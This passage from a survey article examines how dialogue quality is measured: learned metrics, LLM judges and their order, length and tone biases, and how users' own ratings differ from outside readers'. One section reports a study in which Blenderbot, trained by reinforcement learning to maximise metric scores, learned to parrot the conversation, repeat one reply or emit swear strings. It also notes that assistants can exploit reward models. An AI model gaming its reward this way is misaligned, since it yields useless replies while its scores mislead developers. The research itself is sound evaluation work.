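| DEB | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.47 |
| DynaEval | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.73 |
| FED | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.39 |

DEB was among the best metrics at rating single replies but useless for rating whole conversations on the FED set. A conversation can be repetitive or aimless even if each reply is acceptable. FED and DynaEval did better because they were designed for whole conversations, but on the larger DSTC9 set neither had a correlation above 0.12. Even FlowScore, the best metric on that set, did little better. DynaEval's system-level correlation of 0.73 on the same data is mostly due to averaging, as the first section explained.

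### Hidden test data and ratings from the people who chatted

A 2021 competition, part of the tenth Dialog System Technology Challenge (DSTC10), tested whether metrics would work on data their developers had never seen (Zhang, Sedoc and colleagues, 2021, *Automatic Evaluation and Moderation of Open-domain Dialogue Systems*). Nine teams developed metrics using 14 public datasets, and the organisers tested the metrics on five hidden datasets. The rules barred teams from training directly on human quality scores, because models trained that way tend to overfit.

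Every team did worse on the hidden data than on the public datasets. Team 7 had been far ahead on the public datasets, but its average Spearman correlation fell from 0.52 to 0.02. The best average on the hidden data was 0.30, from a team that had scored 0.39 on the public datasets. The organisers' own simple metric improved from 0.14 to 0.18, so the hidden data were not harder for every metric. The teams had probably tailored their metrics to the public datasets, even without training on the ratings.

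These comparisons relied mainly on annotators who had read the conversations, whereas Ji and colleagues collected ratings from the people who had talked to the chatbots. Crowdworkers chatted with ten chatbots, made up of five models with and without an assigned personality, and rated each conversation from 0 to 100 on seven statements, such as "The conversation with the chatbot was fun/enjoyable." The researchers dropped workers who did not rate a deliberately broken chatbot clearly lower than the others. When they repeated the experiment, the chatbots' overall scores in the two runs had a correlation of 0.97, so the ratings gave them a stable standard for comparison.

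FED's average scores for the ten chatbots had a Pearson correlation of 0.59 with the overall ratings, or 0.53 when FED used a larger version of DialoGPT. USR's correlation was −0.23. The word-overlap metrics, which Ji and colleagues calculated on separate test conversations, also had negative correlations, from −0.32 for METEOR to −0.88 for BLEU-4. With only ten chatbots, the 95% confidence interval is about −0.06 to 0.89 for FED's 0.59 and about −0.75 to 0.47 for USR. BLEU-4's correlation is clearly negative, meaning that chatbots with higher BLEU-4 scores tended to get lower ratings in this experiment.

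The correlations varied widely between individual qualities. FED's correlation was 0.84 for avoiding repetition but 0.03 for being interesting and −0.34 for being fun. USR's was −0.71 for avoiding repetition, so it tended to give higher scores to chatbots that people found repetitive. The part of USR that compares a reply with the conversation had a correlation of 0.61 for staying on topic and −0.69 for avoiding repetition. A chatbot that repeats the same words stays on topic but is tiresome to talk to.

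### Replies that exploit the metrics

Besides measuring how a metric correlates with human ratings on a dataset, researchers have looked for bad replies that get high scores. In *Re-evaluating ADEM*, Sai, Das Gupta and colleagues (2019) altered Twitter replies that people had rated 4 or higher on average and compared ADEM's scores before and after.

| Reply | Average ADEM score |
|---|---|
| Original reply | 2.75 |
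| Same words in reverse order | 2.75 |
| Same words, jumbled | 2.73 |
| The conversation so far, repeated | 3.03 |
| "fantastic! how are you?" every time | 3.18 |

The learned scores were all close to the middle of the scale, and word order had almost no effect on them. The reply "fantastic! how are you?" scored higher than the original reply in 87% of the conversations, whatever they were about.

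Sai and colleagues then searched 470,000 tweets for the replies that ADEM would score highest in each conversation. The best replies had an average ADEM score of 3.93, but people gave a sample of 250 top-scoring replies an average rating of 1.9 out of 5. In one conversation, someone said they were getting over a cold. People rated the reply "colds are no good, hope it clears away soon" 5, while ADEM scored it 2.9. People rated "sure, you can get an autographed one right here" 1, while ADEM scored it 3.9.

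ADEM's formula helps to explain this. The values of c, r, M, N, α and β are all fixed for a given conversation and reference, so the score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the reply's vector minus a constant. A reply whose vector lies further in the direction of the weights always scores higher, however far it goes. Sai and colleagues suggested a non-linear formula instead.

In a later experiment, a chatbot generated the bad replies. Deriu, Tuggener and colleagues (2022), in *Probing the Robustness of Trained Metrics for Conversational Dialogue Systems*, used reinforcement learning to train Blenderbot, a strong chatbot at the time, to get the highest possible score from a metric. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out replies and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a high reward, which here was the metric's score. The researchers did this for six metrics on three sets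 of conversations, with ten training runs each, and kept the run with the highest score.

Blenderbot almost always ended up copying the user's words back, giving the same reply to everything, or filling a fixed template with words from the conversation. The table compares some of the resulting scores with those of replies written by people. MAUDE, like USR, was trained to tell real replies from random ones, and ATT was trained to tell human replies from generated ones.

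| Metric | Conversations | What Blenderbot learned to do | Its score | Human replies' score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAUDE | DailyDialog | Same reply every time | 0.985 | 0.898 |
| ATT | PersonaChat | Same string of swear words and symbols | 0.813 | 0.002 |
| USR, real-or-random part | DailyDialog | Copy the conversation | 0.998 | 0.928 |
| USR, overall | PersonaChat | Copy the conversation | 7.54 | 7.51 |
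| USR, overall | DailyDialog | Fill in a template | 7.09 | 7.90 |

When trained with MAUDE as the reward, Blenderbot answered a question about whether a manager had made a decision with "I hope it works out for you. What kind of car did you get?" The reply scored 0.99 out of 1. The overall USR score was harder to inflate through training than the other metrics, but Deriu and colleagues found that copying the conversation raised it without any training. Copying earned 9.43 on DailyDialog, 9.62 on Empathetic Dialogues and 8.93 on PersonaChat, well above the human replies on all three.

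Deriu and colleagues judged these replies to be obviously bad and did not ask anyone to rate them. That judgment is hard to dispute for a string of swear words but less certain for some of the templates. Crowdworkers did rate ordinary replies from several chatbots and from people, and the overall USR score had Spearman correlations of 0.56 to 0.59 with those ratings. These correlations are among the better ones in the field, yet USR still scored parroted replies above human ones.

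### Why a metric can agree with ratings and still fail

A learned metric learns whatever features correlate with quality in its training data, including features that have little to do with quality itself. Suppose half the replies in a dataset are short, and 80% of the short replies are good but only 40% of the long ones. A program that calls every short reply good and every long reply bad would be right 70% of the time. Its verdicts would correlate fairly well with the ratings, even though it uses only the length of the replies and ignores what they say.

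The link between the feature and quality can break in two ways. First, it may not hold for a new chatbot. If all the chatbot's replies are long, the program gives them all low scores, whether they are helpful or useless. Such a break is a likely reason ADEM failed on new Twitter data and team 7's metric collapsed in DSTC10. Second, developers may break the link by using the score as a target. A chatbot trained to raise its score would learn to write short replies, good or bad.

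USR's real-or-random task has the same weakness. A random message is usually about something else, so a program can do well by checking whether the reply and the conversation share a topic. A reply that copies the conversation matches its topic as closely as possible. Few of the random messages in the training data were copies, so USR had little chance to learn that copying is bad.

A developer who tries 50 versions of a chatbot and keeps the one with the best score also selects for the metric's mistakes, although much less strongly than 7,500 rounds of reinforcement learning would. Tuning a system during development, as Mehri and Eskenazi recommended, therefore carries some of this risk.

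### Better data, separate scores and newer metrics

Poor data may explain many of these failures. ADEM was trained on fewer than 3,000 replies with one rating each. The retrospective called a better dataset the highest priority and suggested collecting replies from more kinds of dialogue system, with many ratings for each. DEB is evidence that better data can help. Its training data included irrelevant replies that people wrote to be hard to spot, and it did best of 23 metrics on DailyDialog and Empathetic Dialogues, where shared words are a poor guide to quality. However, its correlations there were no higher than 0.40.

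Another answer is to score each quality separately. People want different things from a conversation. In Mehri and Eskenazi's study, one annotator gave most weight to how natural a reply was, while another cared more about whether it used the given fact. USR's weights can be adjusted to suit an application or a single user. When Mehri and Eskenazi predicted the overall rating from the annotators' own ratings of the five qualities, the Spearman correlation was 0.97, which they took as a sign that the five qualities covered nearly everything that mattered. But the same annotators gave both sets of ratings, and they had been told to base the overall rating on the others. The correlation therefore shows that these annotators were consistent, but not whether a user's satisfaction depends on the same five qualities.

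Combining metrics also helps a little, since a reply that scores too high on one may not score too high on another. Yeh and colleagues found that a simple average of all their metrics had a Spearman correlation with human ratings of 0.47 on Topical-Chat and 0.53 on PersonaChat, better than any single metric. On DailyDialog it was only 0.15. The three best teams in DSTC10 all combined several scores.

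By 2025 and 2026, developers had largely turned from special-purpose metrics such as USR to large language models that rate conversations according to a written prompt (covered in the next section). Reward models still use ADEM's approach of learning from human judgements. They learn from people's choices between replies, and developers use their scores to train assistants such as ChatGPT. A reward model thus has the same role as MAUDE in Deriu and colleagues' experiment. To keep the assistant from exploiting the reward model's errors, developers commonly penalise the assistant for drifting too far from its original behaviour and collect fresh human judgements of its new replies.

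## Language models as judges of conversations

An LLM judge is a large language model that rates replies or conversations according to a written prompt. Developers usually use a general model, such as one behind ChatGPT or Claude, without training it on ratings. They can change what the judge measures by rewriting the prompt, whereas changing what ADEM measures would take thousands of new ratings.

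### How a judge reaches its verdict

To judge the shoe-return chat from the first section, a developer could write a prompt that contains a rubric, the transcript and instructions for the answer. The rubric states what to assess and what each score means, such as 1 if the customer's problem remains unsolved and 5 if the customer got everything without delay. The instructions might ask for two sentences of explanation and then a number, which a program extracts from the model's reply. Developers ask for the explanation first because reasoning before scoring may improve the score.

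In pointwise judging, a language model rates a single conversation or reply. In pairwise judging, it reads two conversations, or two replies to the same message, and chooses the better one.

Pointwise scores are easy to collect but hard to interpret, because each model uses the scale differently. In *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025), an evaluation of healthcare chatbots, two LLM judges scored nearly every reply close to the top mark, while people gave lower and more varied scores. Pairwise judging avoids the scale, but it measures preference instead of satisfaction and doubles the text the judge has to read.

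A language model may be better at comparing conversations than at scoring them, or the reverse. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on pairs of conversations, one of which contained a planted flaw, such as an answer that contradicted an earlier one. A model got credit only if it chose the right conversation, located the flaw and named its type. When the same models scored conversations from 1 to 10 instead, the resulting ranking of models had a Spearman correlation of 0.81 with the pairwise ranking.

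### Order, length and tone

A judge that compares two answers should reach the same verdict whichever it reads first. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) swapped the order of the answers in 439 pairs and counted how many verdicts changed. They also sent each original prompt twice to measure how often verdicts changed by chance. They calculated bias as the percentage of verdicts that changed after a swap minus the percentage that changed after a plain repetition. The two older judges, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, had biases of 37 and 21 percentage points. Five models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, had biases of 6 points or less.

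Cheaper models can still be badly biased by the order in which they see the answers. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, showed 21 judges every pair of answers in both orders, so an unbiased judge would choose the first answer half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro was within 0.2 percentage points of half, but the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash was 12.5 points from half and Qwen 3 8B was 19.2. Both of these less accurate judges nearly always repeated their verdicts when asked again, so consistent verdicts don't show that a judge is unbiased. Developers can reduce the problem by asking in both orders and accepting only verdicts that agree.

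Judges also used to favour long answers. Lukassen and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding, meaning extra text that adds nothing, while the five 2026 models punished it. When the researchers padded the better of two answers, all five switched to the worse one often enough to count as biased. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict in any of their 21 judges. But *PRIMEAPE* (2026) found that GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B, both among those 21, favoured length more than people did, by about 11 and 10 points. Whether a judge appears biased towards length therefore depends on the test.

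Removing these biases would still not tell a judge that the user in the Apple Watch example wanted a shorter bio.

Judges have been slower to improve at ignoring tone. When Lukassen and colleagues had a model rewrite an answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, the 2026 judges were as easily swayed as the older ones. Judges also seem to do better on text that they wrote. GPT-5.5 ranked second among the judges that Tang and colleagues tested on conversations it had written. When Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the conversations instead, GPT-5.5 fell to seventh and Opus 4.7 rose from eleventh to third, while the order of the other 19 judges barely changed.

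### Agreement with outside readers

Researchers usually validate a judge by comparing its verdicts with those of people who read or heard the same material. They often report the percentage of matching verdicts, or Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. If a judge and a person agree on 85 of 100 pairs and each picks either answer half the time, the agreement expected by chance is 50%, so κ is (0.85 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50), or 0.70.

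Judges agree well with people when the question is concrete. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), annotators decided whether a reply broke a stated rule. The judge agreed with them 86.7% of the time, almost as often as they agreed with one another (88.9%). *MultiTalk* (2026) compared judges with human raters on 100 samples of spoken conversation among several speakers, and the better judge reached a Spearman correlation of 0.90. The samples came from five systems, so some of that correlation may reflect large differences between systems.

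*Conversation Is a Two-Body Problem* (2026) had Claude Opus 5 and five human experts answer the same questions about 100 spoken conversations. The model agreed with the majority of the experts 89.3% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other between 77% and 88% of the time. This comparison favours the model, because a majority is more reliable than any one member. For example, if five experts and a model each independently answer a two-choice question correctly 85% of the time, any two experts agree 74.5% of the time, but the model agrees with the majority of the experts 83% of the time. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026), which studied descriptions of computer code, found that such pooled labels often make judges appear to match or surpass people when the raters disagree.

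Language models are worse judges of some kinds of conversation. In *Style over Substance*, Samanta, Shohan and colleagues found that judgments by GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Flash barely agreed with people's judgments of social conversations among several speakers, with a kappa of 0.11 to 0.17. In *Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026), a language model rated 360 conversations with coding agents. Its coherence ratings had a kappa of 0.51 with human ratings, but when people clearly rated one system above another, it ranked the two in the same order 84% of the time. As with older metrics, averaging over many conversations hides errors on individual ones.

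A judge can also agree with human reviewers on most conversations and still miss failures that are rare but important. If 5 of 100 conversations go badly and a judge approves all 100, it agrees with a careful reviewer 95% of the time but misses all five failures. For *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) read every transcript in several batches from a deployed agent that takes food and drink orders. In one batch, the agent's built-in judge had caught only two of the nine recurring problems that the human review confirmed.

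### Conversations rated by the people who had them

The test by Züfle and colleagues, mentioned in the first section, is a rarer kind because the participants themselves rated their conversations. The strangers talked for at least 25 minutes, and the researchers combined their survey answers on matters such as enjoyment into one success score per conversation. Each model rated the conversations from 0 to 10, using either the transcript or the recording. The best correlation with the success scores was 0.32. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, that judge puts two random conversations in the right order about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

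The researchers also tested the judges on two sets of pairs. One paired each of the 91 most successful conversations with each of the 35 least successful. The other contained 1,000 less extreme pairs, in which the two conversations' success scores differed by more than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The baseline was a rule that always chose the longer transcript.

A separate test used 200 phone-style calls about booking or changing a flight, 160 with one of four AI systems and 40 with a human agent. An average of four people compared the calls about each task in pairs, judging which agent had handled the task better and which sounded more human. In this test, the rule was to choose the shorter call.

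| Comparison | Length rule | Best LLM judge | Human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers, most against least successful | 83.2% | 94.3% | not measured |
| Strangers, ordinary pairs | 61.3% | 66.4% | not measured |
| Calls, handling of the task | 65.0% | 64.7% | 84.2% |
| Calls, sounding human | 60.4% | 67.2% | 86.7% |

The judges separated the extremes well, but the extremes are only 126 of the 1,636 conversations, less than 8%. On ordinary pairs, the best judge was only five points better than a rule that ignores what anyone said. On the calls, no judge beat the rule at identifying which agent had handled the task better, and one judge given the recordings was right only 38.4% of the time.

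The rules are opposite because length can be a good sign in free conversation and a bad one in a task (see the first section). A judge that always scored length the same way would therefore do badly on one of the two.

Two of the models also chose whichever conversation came first about 90% of the time when comparing conversations directly. Comparing conversations gave no clear advantage over scoring each one separately, and recordings gave no consistent advantage over transcripts.

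All four judges in the study were small open models, so the results are a poor guide to what Claude Opus 5 could do. The figures are for each model's best prompt, which was chosen on the same data, so they are slightly optimistic. Outsiders rated the calls for task handling and humanness, so the half of the study that covered calls did not measure the callers' satisfaction.

Züfle and colleagues also offer a way to make average scores from different judges easier to compare. A new judge rates 32 conversations whose success scores are known, and a formula shifts and stretches its scores to match the known ones. This adjustment does not change the judge's Spearman correlation with the participants' answers.

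### A research assistant and its users

*Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (Balepur, Hamada et al., 2026) compared LLM judges with users of MyScholarQA, a personalised research assistant. The assistant reads papers that a researcher has chosen and writes a profile of the researcher's interests. When the researcher asks a question, it suggests ways to tailor the answer, such as adding a section on metrics, then writes a report using the suggestions the researcher accepts.

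The team first tested the assistant offline, with simulated users and an LLM judge. The assistant got the best score on three of the five measures of report quality. The team had validated the judge in the usual way, by comparing its verdicts with one team member's, and the two had agreed on 82% to 97% of the yes-or-no questions.

Then 21 computer science researchers used the assistant in 90-minute interviews, with their own questions and papers that interested them. They gave 1,044 verdicts on profile statements, suggestions and parts of reports, and were satisfied with 73%. The team read the rest and found nine common faults, none of which the offline metrics had detected.

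| Output | Fault | Share of disliked outputs of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Terms or details that don't fit the user's field | 27.6% |
| Profile | Applies something from a few papers to all the user's work | 17.9% |
| Profile | States a convention of the whole field as if it were personal | 12.8% |
| Profile | Draws a false contrast ("You are X, not Y") | 12.2% |
| Suggestion | Too narrow | 43.8% |
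| Suggestion | Too far from the question | 23.6% |
| Report | Too vague | 38.0% |
| Report | Wrong style or format | 25.3% |
| Report | Ignores part of an accepted suggestion | 22.8% |

The judge checked, for example, whether profile statements agreed with the cited papers, but no metric measured whether a suggestion was too narrow for the particular user. Some less common complaints would be hard to put into any rubric. Users rejected profile statements that were accurate but unimportant to them, and suggestions they doubted the assistant could carry out.

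The team next tested whether LLM judges could predict users' verdicts when told which fault to look for. For each fault, they matched every output that a user had disliked because of it with two that the same user had liked. One was chosen at random, and the other was a "hard" negative, the liked output closest in style to the disliked one. Hard negatives stop a judge from succeeding through surface features such as length. Four judges each saw what the user had seen, along with a definition of the fault and six solved examples, and predicted whether the user had liked each output.

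The four judges were compared with a majority-class baseline, which always gives the most common answer. Two-thirds of the outputs were liked, so always answering "liked" is right about 67% of the time but never identifies an unhappy user. None of the judges did significantly better than this baseline for any of the nine faults.

The judges could still have had some ability to tell disliked outputs from liked ones. Suppose a test contains 30 disliked and 60 liked outputs, and a judge flags 15 of the disliked ones and 18 of the liked ones. It flags disliked outputs more often than liked ones (50% against 30%), but it gets only 57 of 90 right, or 63%, and so loses to the baseline. The samples were also small, with about 280 disliked outputs in total spread over many faults, so the test could easily have missed a modest advantage.

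Balepur and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only one assistant and that another prompt or judge might do better. Using three examples or none instead of six did not help, and neither did removing the definitions of the faults. The researchers also caution that interviews capture what users expect to find useful, which may differ from what helps them over time.

### An LLM's score reported as human satisfaction

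Some researchers measure user satisfaction with an LLM judge and collect no ratings from users. *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 378 conversations in which people asked chatbots for programming help. The conversations came from public collections that contain no satisfaction ratings, so the researchers had a DeepSeek model score every reply from 1 to 5 and reported the result as human satisfaction. Scores were highest for answers about databases (3.99) and lowest for help with fixing configuration problems (2.69), and they fell as conversations grew longer.

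Two experts and two graduate students reviewed a sample to check the scores, looking for signs such as thanks or complaints in the user's next message. Their verdicts matched the model's in more than 87% of cases. But like the model, the reviewers were not the users, so the check shows only that they and the model interpreted the conversations similarly. A user who gave up and left after receiving broken code would look much the same to both as one who left satisfied. The researchers note that their method could overlook abandoned conversations.

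A second check by Zhang and colleagues was less reassuring. Student annotators scored 112 conversations for overall satisfaction, and GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o tended to score the same conversations higher. This does not directly contradict the 87%, because these models were older than the DeepSeek judge and rated whole conversations instead of single replies. But it suggests that a judge's average score may be too high even when its rankings are plausible, which matters if a company wants to know how many of its users are unhappy.

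The differences between tasks may well be real, since failed attempts to fix a configuration are frustrating. But the study used a model's estimates of user satisfaction instead of asking the users. This practice is common in research on personalisation, where one would expect users' opinions to matter most. Balepur and colleagues examined 31 papers on the subject from a major 2025 conference. More than half used LLM judges, and only two had real users try the system and give feedback.

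### Better prompts, more context and stronger models

Stronger models have helped with some tasks, so one could argue that these failures come from weak judges and poor prompts, and that both will improve. Norman and colleagues tested judges on JudgeBench, whose answers are objectively right or wrong, and on MT-Bench, where experts chose the answers they preferred. The table shows the kappa between each judge's verdicts and the correct or preferred answers.

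| Judge | Released | JudgeBench (correctness) | MT-Bench (preference) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 0.84 | 0.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 0.88 | 0.49 |

Newer models were much better at recognising correct answers but only slightly better at predicting preferences. One reason is that people disagree about preferences, which limits how well any judge can do. *MindTailor* (2026) notes that in the 2023 study that introduced MT-Bench, two people agreed about 81% of the time when neither called a tie. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the experts on 85% of the pairs that the experts had not called a tie, so there was little room for improvement. Gemini's kappa is lower than expected from 85% agreement,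 probably because kappa also counts the ties.

A user's judgment of a conversation is more like a preference than a correct answer. A stronger language model judge will notice more of the factual errors and contradictions that make users unhappy, but it will improve less where satisfaction depends on taste.

Better prompts have a mixed record. Tang and colleagues studied the mistakes of Claude Opus 4.7 and wrote four new prompts to prevent them, using techniques such as decision rules and step-by-step reasoning. None made it as good as the older Opus 4.6 with the original prompt, so they recommend switching judges over tuning prompts. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 was the strongest judge after extensive work on the prompts, but its scores correlated only 0.34 and 0.35 with people's ratings of intentionality and style. Concrete rubrics do help, as the results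 on broken rules show, but a developer can only write a rubric for faults that someone has already noticed. The nine faults in MyScholarQA were discovered because users complained about them.

Giving the judge more context is the most promising of the three, since a judge cannot account for needs that the transcript doesn't mention. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) therefore gives its judge a profile and history of each user. But the judges that Balepur and colleagues tested had the user's papers and still did not beat the baseline. Users' expectations are harder to supply as context, and *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) found that evaluations of language models reflected those expectations more than the models' performance.

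The two direct tests against users' ratings leave the question partly open, because Züfle and colleagues used small models, and Balepur and colleagues had few users and no judge trained for the task. A frontier model from late 2026 might well exceed a correlation of 0.32. Balepur and colleagues suggest training a reward model on real users' verdicts, but developers would then have to collect many more of the ratings that LLM judges are supposed to replace.

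## Users' own ratings compared with outside readers' ratings

Because users' ratings are scarce, researchers often hire outsiders to estimate them. For *Simulating User Satisfaction for the Evaluation of Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021), 40 annotators read existing conversations and rated the user's satisfaction from 1 to 5, after each exchange and overall. In *Understanding User Satisfaction with Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2022), Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke had five crowdworkers rate each of 40 conversations in which one person recommended films to another. They told the workers to rely on evidence in the text, not their own taste. The workers still disagreed too much about eight conversations to settle whether those conversations had been satisfactory.

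Both studies assume that a careful reader can recover what the user felt. Researchers who evaluate search engines have long worked on a similar assumption, which they call the Cranfield paradigm after experiments of the 1960s on indexing documents. But a transcript leaves out several things that affect satisfaction:

- The user's goal may not be fully stated. The person who wanted an Instagram bio mentioned that it should be short only after seeing a long one.
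- The user may already know what the system tells them, so an answer that looks informative to the reader can be useless to the user.
- The user had expectations before typing anything.
- Some users want a full explanation and others lose patience after two sentences.
- Most transcripts don't show how long the user waited or how much effort the conversation took.

*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* found that expectations can affect how users rate a language model. Each of 162 people used one of six models after reading a page that described it accurately, as a better model, or as a worse one. Before using the model, people who had read the flattering description rated its intelligence 5.46 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.79 for those who had read the unflattering one. After three tasks the gap was smaller but still present, although the description had no effect on the quality of the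 work. Changes in people's impressions depended on whether they felt the model had met their expectations, and hardly at all on the quality of what they produced. The same people reported both their impressions and whether the model had met their expectations, so a good mood could have raised both. Still, an outside reader of the transcripts would not know which description a user had seen.

### A search assistant played by people

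*Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search* (Chu, Ai and colleagues, 2022) provides the most detailed comparison of users' ratings with outsiders' ratings. Over 45 days, 51 users at a Chinese university put their own questions to a simulated AI search assistant, played by 25 other people who looked up answers with search engines and typed them in. After each of the 1,131 conversations, the user rated every reply and then the whole conversation from 0 to 4.

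Nine outsiders, in groups of three, then rated the conversations. They first read each conversation in full and tried to put themselves in the user's place. When the three disagreed, they revised their ratings over several rounds, and Chu and colleagues checked after each round whether the ratings had moved closer to the user's. The table shows the results for whole conversations. Fleiss' kappa is a version of Cohen's kappa for more than two raters, and the comparison with the user uses the median of the three outsiders' ratings.

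| Stage | Agreement among outsiders (kappa, five grades) | Same rating as the user, five grades | Same rating as the user, top two grades merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each outsider rates alone | −0.13 | 33% | 62% |
| Each learns that the three disagree and reviews their own rating | 0.18 | 31% | 62% |
| Each sees the other two ratings and may revise | 0.40 | 36% | 64% |
| The three meet and discuss | 0.96 | 35% | 63% |
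| Instead of a meeting, a senior annotator decides from their written reasons | – | 38% | 66% |

After discussion, the outside readers agreed almost perfectly with one another, but their ratings were hardly any closer to the users' own. This makes sense if they all lacked the same information. For example, three readers who see a polite, complete answer and don't know that the user waited ten minutes for it can easily agree that the conversation went well.

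The outsiders probably matched users more often overall than the percentages suggest. When all three independently gave the same rating, the user had given it too in 62% of conversations on five grades, and in 91% with the top two grades merged. When only two of the three agreed, the user matched them in 48% of conversations on five grades. More than 85% of conversations had either three equal ratings or two equal ratings with the third one grade away, so a match rate of 33% across all of them is hardly possible. Every match rate for whole conversations in the table is a multiple of 1/159. The table therefore probably covers 159 conversations that the outsiders had found hard to agree on, and the match rate for all 1,131 is more likely between 40% and 60% on five grades. If the table does cover only those 159, discussion raised the number of matches from 53 to 55.

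Taking the majority rating doesn't solve the problem either. When two outside readers gave the same rating and a third gave a different one, the user's own rating matched the third reader's in 37% of conversations on a five-point scale and 36% on a satisfied-or-dissatisfied scale.

Users' ratings might also differ from outsiders' ratings only because some people rate more generously than others. To test this, Chu and colleagues took pairs of conversations that the same user had rated differently and checked whether outsiders ranked them in the same order. They did for 71% of pairs, both before and after discussion. In a second test, which paired a satisfying conversation with a dissatisfying one from the same user, outsiders rated the satisfying one higher 65% of the time before discussion and 69% after.

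The researchers then examined 33 conversations in which the user's and the outsiders' ratings differed by at least two grades. The user gave the lower rating in 29 of them, so the outsiders were mostly too optimistic in these extreme cases. In 21 of the 29, the user left a comment explaining why. Eight users thought the replies were too short and three thought they were too long. Two complained of slow replies, and others found the assistant one-sided, aggressive or out of date. Chu and colleagues concluded that the main cause was differing patience with the length of replies. The Apple Watch user made the same kind of complaint.

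The assistant in this study was a person, so the findings about speed and length may not transfer directly to today's chatbots, which reply within seconds and often at length. Most participants were university students or staff under 36.

### Role-played chats with four chatbots

Svikhnushina and Pu (2024), in *Online vs Offline*, ran a similar comparison on 1,920 chats with four chatbots. Users had talked to a chatbot for six turns while acting out an assigned emotion and situation, half of them positive and half negative. Afterwards they rated the chat's overall quality on a three-point scale, along with qualities such as empathy and politeness. In October 2023, three crowdworkers read each chat and answered the same questions.

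For single chats, the outside readers' ratings had a Spearman correlation of 0.32 with the users' ratings. GPT-4's ratings of the same chats, made with detailed instructions, had a correlation of 0.58. Users rated chats about happy situations differently from chats about unhappy ones, and the size of the differences between chatbots depended on the mood of the situation. Neither effect was statistically significant in the outside readers' ratings.

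The correlation was low partly because the crowdworkers barely agreed with one another. Their Krippendorff's alpha (where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) was 0.11 for overall quality and 0.05 for politeness. Averaging the ratings of more readers would probably have raised the correlation somewhat. Svikhnushina and Pu also found alphas around 0 for the DSTC9 conversations, on which even the best learned metrics had correlations below 0.15. Those metrics may have done badly partly because the annotators' ratings were too inconsistent for any metric to predict.

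GPT-4's correlation of 0.58 with users' ratings is well above the 0.32 that Züfle and colleagues found with small models, but the four chatbots differed so much in quality that scores based only on which chatbot was talking would also do well. The published test statistic for the differences between chatbots, F = 257.92 with 3 and 1,673 degrees of freedom, implies that the choice of chatbot explains about 3 × 257.92 / (3 × 257.92 + 1,673), or 32%, of the variation in users' ratings, leaving aside differences between users. The square root of that share is 0.56, so giving every chat with the same chatbot the same score could have produced a correlation of between 0.5 and 0.6 with users' ratings. GPT-4 may therefore have been good at identifying the weaker chatbots without being good at identifying unhappy users.

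The averages for each chatbot support this reading. When Svikhnushina and Pu compared these instead of single chats, the Pearson correlation with users' ratings was 0.97 for outside human readers and 0.99 for GPT-4. As with automatic metrics, averaging hides errors on single chats. The users were also acting out assigned situations, so their ratings may reflect how well the chatbot handled the situation more than how satisfied they were.

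### Does it help to choose better readers or give them more?

The crowdworkers may be to blame, since they were anonymous and had little financial incentive to pay attention to detail. Finch, Finch and Choi (2023), in *Exploring the Impact of Human Evaluator Group on Chat-Oriented Dialogue Evaluation*, therefore had different kinds of outsiders rate the same conversations. They used 400 chats that students had held with four chatbots and rated themselves. Eight other students, 32 crowdworkers from an annotation company and three chatbot developers then rated some or all of these chats.

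The instructions defined overall quality as including satisfaction. On this rating, the alpha between the students who had chatted and the outside readers was 0.28 for other students, 0.23 for crowdworkers and 0.34 for developers. The developers agreed much better with one another (0.61), but not much better with the users than the other outsiders did. They also saw larger differences between the chatbots than any other group did. There were only three developers, so this may reflect those individuals, but Finch and colleagues advise against using developers to predict how ordinary people would rate a chatbot.

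The other outside readers were more useful for comparing chatbots. Finch and colleagues measured the gap between two chatbots as the difference between their average ratings divided by the spread of the ratings. On most qualities, the gaps found by students and crowdworkers were within about 0.2 of each other, which would seldom change a decision. Finch and colleagues also cite two Amazon studies. In one, which covered 15 chatbots, users' and employees' average ratings had a correlation of 0.93. The other reported low agreement on individual conversations.

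Letting outsiders watch video of a conversation also has a limited effect on how closely their ratings match the user's. *Analyzing Differences in Subjective Annotations by Participants and Third-party Annotators* (Komatani, Takeda and Okada, 2023) used recordings of people chatting in Japanese with an animated character controlled by a hidden operator. Right after the chat, 60 participants watched their own recordings and rated how much they had enjoyed each exchange. Five outsiders also watched each recording and rated the participant's enjoyment. The correlation between a participant's ratings and the outsiders' average ratings had a mean of 0.43 but ranged from 0.01 to 0.79 across participants, apparently because some people hide their feelings more than others.

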